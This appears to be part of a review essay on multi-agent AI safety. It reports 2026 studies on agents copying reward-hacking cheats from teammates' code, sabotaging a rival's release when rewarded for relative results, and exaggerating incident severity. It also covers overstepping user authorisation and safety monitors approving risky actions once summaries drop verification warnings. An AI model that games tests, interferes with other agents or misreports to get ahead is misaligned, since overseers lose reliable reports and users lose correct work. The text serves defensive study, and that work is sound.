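Agents can also pick up bad conduct from one another when nobody is trying to spread it. One example is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

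Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade the agent to tailor its code to the tests and told it to report a task it could not complete. The agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". A third of these agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

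A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

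Two explanations are plausible, and both probably contribute. Agents may treat the label "accepted" as permission, which would explain why changing only the label changed the result so much. Agents can also learn a working method from the record, which would explain why so many copied even rejected cheats.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this gap could exist because all agents are more likely to cheat on certain problems, so the experiments with planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating. Cheating in the networks rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. No agents cheated on the next problem.

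Warnings were much less effective when they came after the cheat had been recorded as accepted. In small teams, 82% of agents cheated after such a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may not behave this way. *Reward hacking as a transmissible strategy in multi-agent coding systems*, another 2026 paper, which Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

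Unlike the cheating agents, an installed Android app doesn't start taking shortcuts because another app on the phone got away with them, though developers may copy them from one another. Permission checks don't help much against this cheating, because the agents used only the tools they needed for honest work.

Android's separation of apps is more relevant. If agents couldn't read one another's submissions, as apps can't open one another's files, they couldn't copy cheats, but they also couldn't build on good work. Vaid suggests a narrower restriction, accepting code only after it passes tests the agents can't see, which would hide the answers but still let agents read one another's work.

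### Overstepping with nobody attacking

Many defences in earlier sections assume that an agent oversteps because hostile text has steered it. SEAgent's policy against confused deputies, for example, applies only when the chain includes an agent labelled as unverified. *Permitted but Unauthorized* tested agents without any hostile text. It counted as a violation any permitted action that fell outside the agent's assignment and changed something, such as cancelling another agent's job.

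In the main experiment, two agents each prepared a software release on shared machines before a deadline. Written instructions told each agent which release was its own, but both had the technical permission to cancel either. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two agents' scores. The first agent's reward was

R₁ = (1 − λ)S₁ + λ(50 + (S₁ − S₂)/2).

With λ = 0, an agent gained nothing by harming the other. With λ = 1, only the difference between their results counted, so an agent heading for 0 while its rival headed for 100 could raise its reward from 0 to 50 by wrecking the rival's release.

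The researchers also varied whether the agent's list of possible actions included actions against the rival, and whether the list stated what those actions would achieve. The table shows the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered.

| Reward | Actions against the rival | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
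| Own result | Listed with their effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative result | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative result | Listed with their effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Agents had the tool for interfering in every run, but they used it only when someone had shown them the action, and mostly when they had a reason to take it. A developer can easily create both conditions by accident, by letting a framework list everything on a shared system and asking an agent to beat the others.

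Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did not interfere in any of 100 runs. Their stated reasons were mostly that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and seldom that the other agent's work was outside their assignment. A model that holds back for fear of harm might still overstep where it sees none. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

The set-up was artificial, and the agent that started behind never finished its own release in 1,247 runs, so its honest option may have looked hopeless. A broader test suggests that the problem extends beyond rivalry. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one example, a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some. Four models overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. They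 overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%), and giving them more time to reason made almost no difference. Because the tasks came from known failures, the rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in everyday use.

Agents may not recognise that they have to check whether a request is authorised. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested office agents that had to look this up. Some read protected records before checking whether they were allowed to, and others refused legitimate work. When the instructions named the necessary checks, all four models tested succeeded on 97% to 100% of the tasks that required them.

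The Android research came closer to predicting this failure, in which an agent cancelled a rival's job, than any other in this section. Wijesekera and colleagues had already found apps reading data for no reason that their users could see. An analyst could find that behaviour in the app because a developer had written it there, but nobody had written the decision to cancel the job into the agent.

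An Android-style defence also works well here. *Permitted but Unauthorized* tested one in a second simulation, where two agents handled security incidents and both could finish in time. A fixed rule blocked any action on an incident that belonged to the other agent. Without the rule, Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. With the rule, there was no interference and neither agent missed a deadline. The rule required no extra calls to a model.

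A few agents still exaggerated the severity of their own incidents to get ahead in the queue. The fixed rule couldn't stop them because it checked who owned what, and an agent is allowed to rate its own incident. When a second model did the checking instead, one such exaggeration made the other agent miss its deadline.

### Warnings that disappear in a summary

Agents constantly shorten the messages they pass on, and can easily drop a warning. Suppose a supplier's agent tells the restaurant's agent that the owner has agreed to a larger order, and the restaurant's agent notes that nobody has confirmed this. If a summary keeps the claim but drops the note, the next agent sees an approved order.

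*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how this affects a safety monitor, a model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The test used 40 risky actions that would be fine with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to company data. Each came with a claim that the action was authorised. One version marked the claim as unverified and coming from another agent, and the other left out the marker.

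| Monitor | Approved with the marker | Approved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | nearly 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% |

Mistral 7B and several other monitors approved most of the actions even with the marker, so keeping it would not have protected them.

Ordinary software lost the warning without any attacker. Models that wrote summaries dropped its meaning in 10% to 13% of cases, and models that compressed notes for long-term memory did so in 36% to 90%. When Hu put a summariser, a memory and a monitor in a row, approval of the risky actions rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%, depending on the monitor.

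A better summariser kept the wording in 98% of cases, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summariser tended to state the authorisation first and mention the missing verification at the end, so the warning was no longer clearly attached to the claim. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two of the Qwen models, but it made a smaller one worse and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests.

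Most of these models are small or old, and newer ones may summarise more carefully. But the coding agents that Triedman and colleagues tested used larger models, and they also failed to pass on their warnings.

The Android papers did not describe this problem, but the mobile defences suggest a good solution. TaintDroid stored its labels outside the data. Hu likewise recommends storing the verification status in a separate field that is tied to the claim and read directly by the monitor, but did not build such a system. In the restaurant's case, the order would stay marked as unconfirmed until the owner confirmed it, however often agents summarised it.

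Taint explosion could return here if a whole summary is marked as unconfirmed because of one unconfirmed claim. Keeping each claim separate avoids this, but only if the summariser doesn't merge them.

### How far permission limits cap the damage

One can reply that the cause of a bad decision matters less than what the agent can do as a result. Hagverdiyev (2026) tested this in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* by separating the model's decision from its effect. Five small models worked on 128 office tasks in which a document contained a malicious instruction. The experiment recorded each model's next request, then submitted that same request under different permissions.

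With a broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. None did when permissions were limited to the task, although the models made the same 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The limits did not block any request the task allowed. But Hagverdiyev wrote the permissions for each task by hand and did not check whether the agents finished their work correctly. After a refusal, one of the models found an acceptable way to continue only about half the time.

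The same limits would have held if the agent had got the bad idea from a teammate or come up with it on its own. An infected agent can't pay anyone if it lacks permission to make payments, and an agent that decides by itself to cancel a rival's job can't do so without permission. This is the strongest reason to keep using Android's approach even for failures that Android never had.

Limits on an agent's permissions do not prevent harm within its task, such as code written to fool a test or an exaggerated severity rating. The limits also have to stay fixed while the agents work. Otherwise, a monitor could widen an agent's permissions because a summary records the owner's approval but leaves out a warning.

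Self-repeating messages weaken the limits in another way, because each limit usually applies to one agent. An agent that can spend $50 can't do much harm, but 200 such agents that receive the same message can together spend $10,000. Preventing that requires a running total like the one in Pandey and colleagues' guard, but kept for the whole group.
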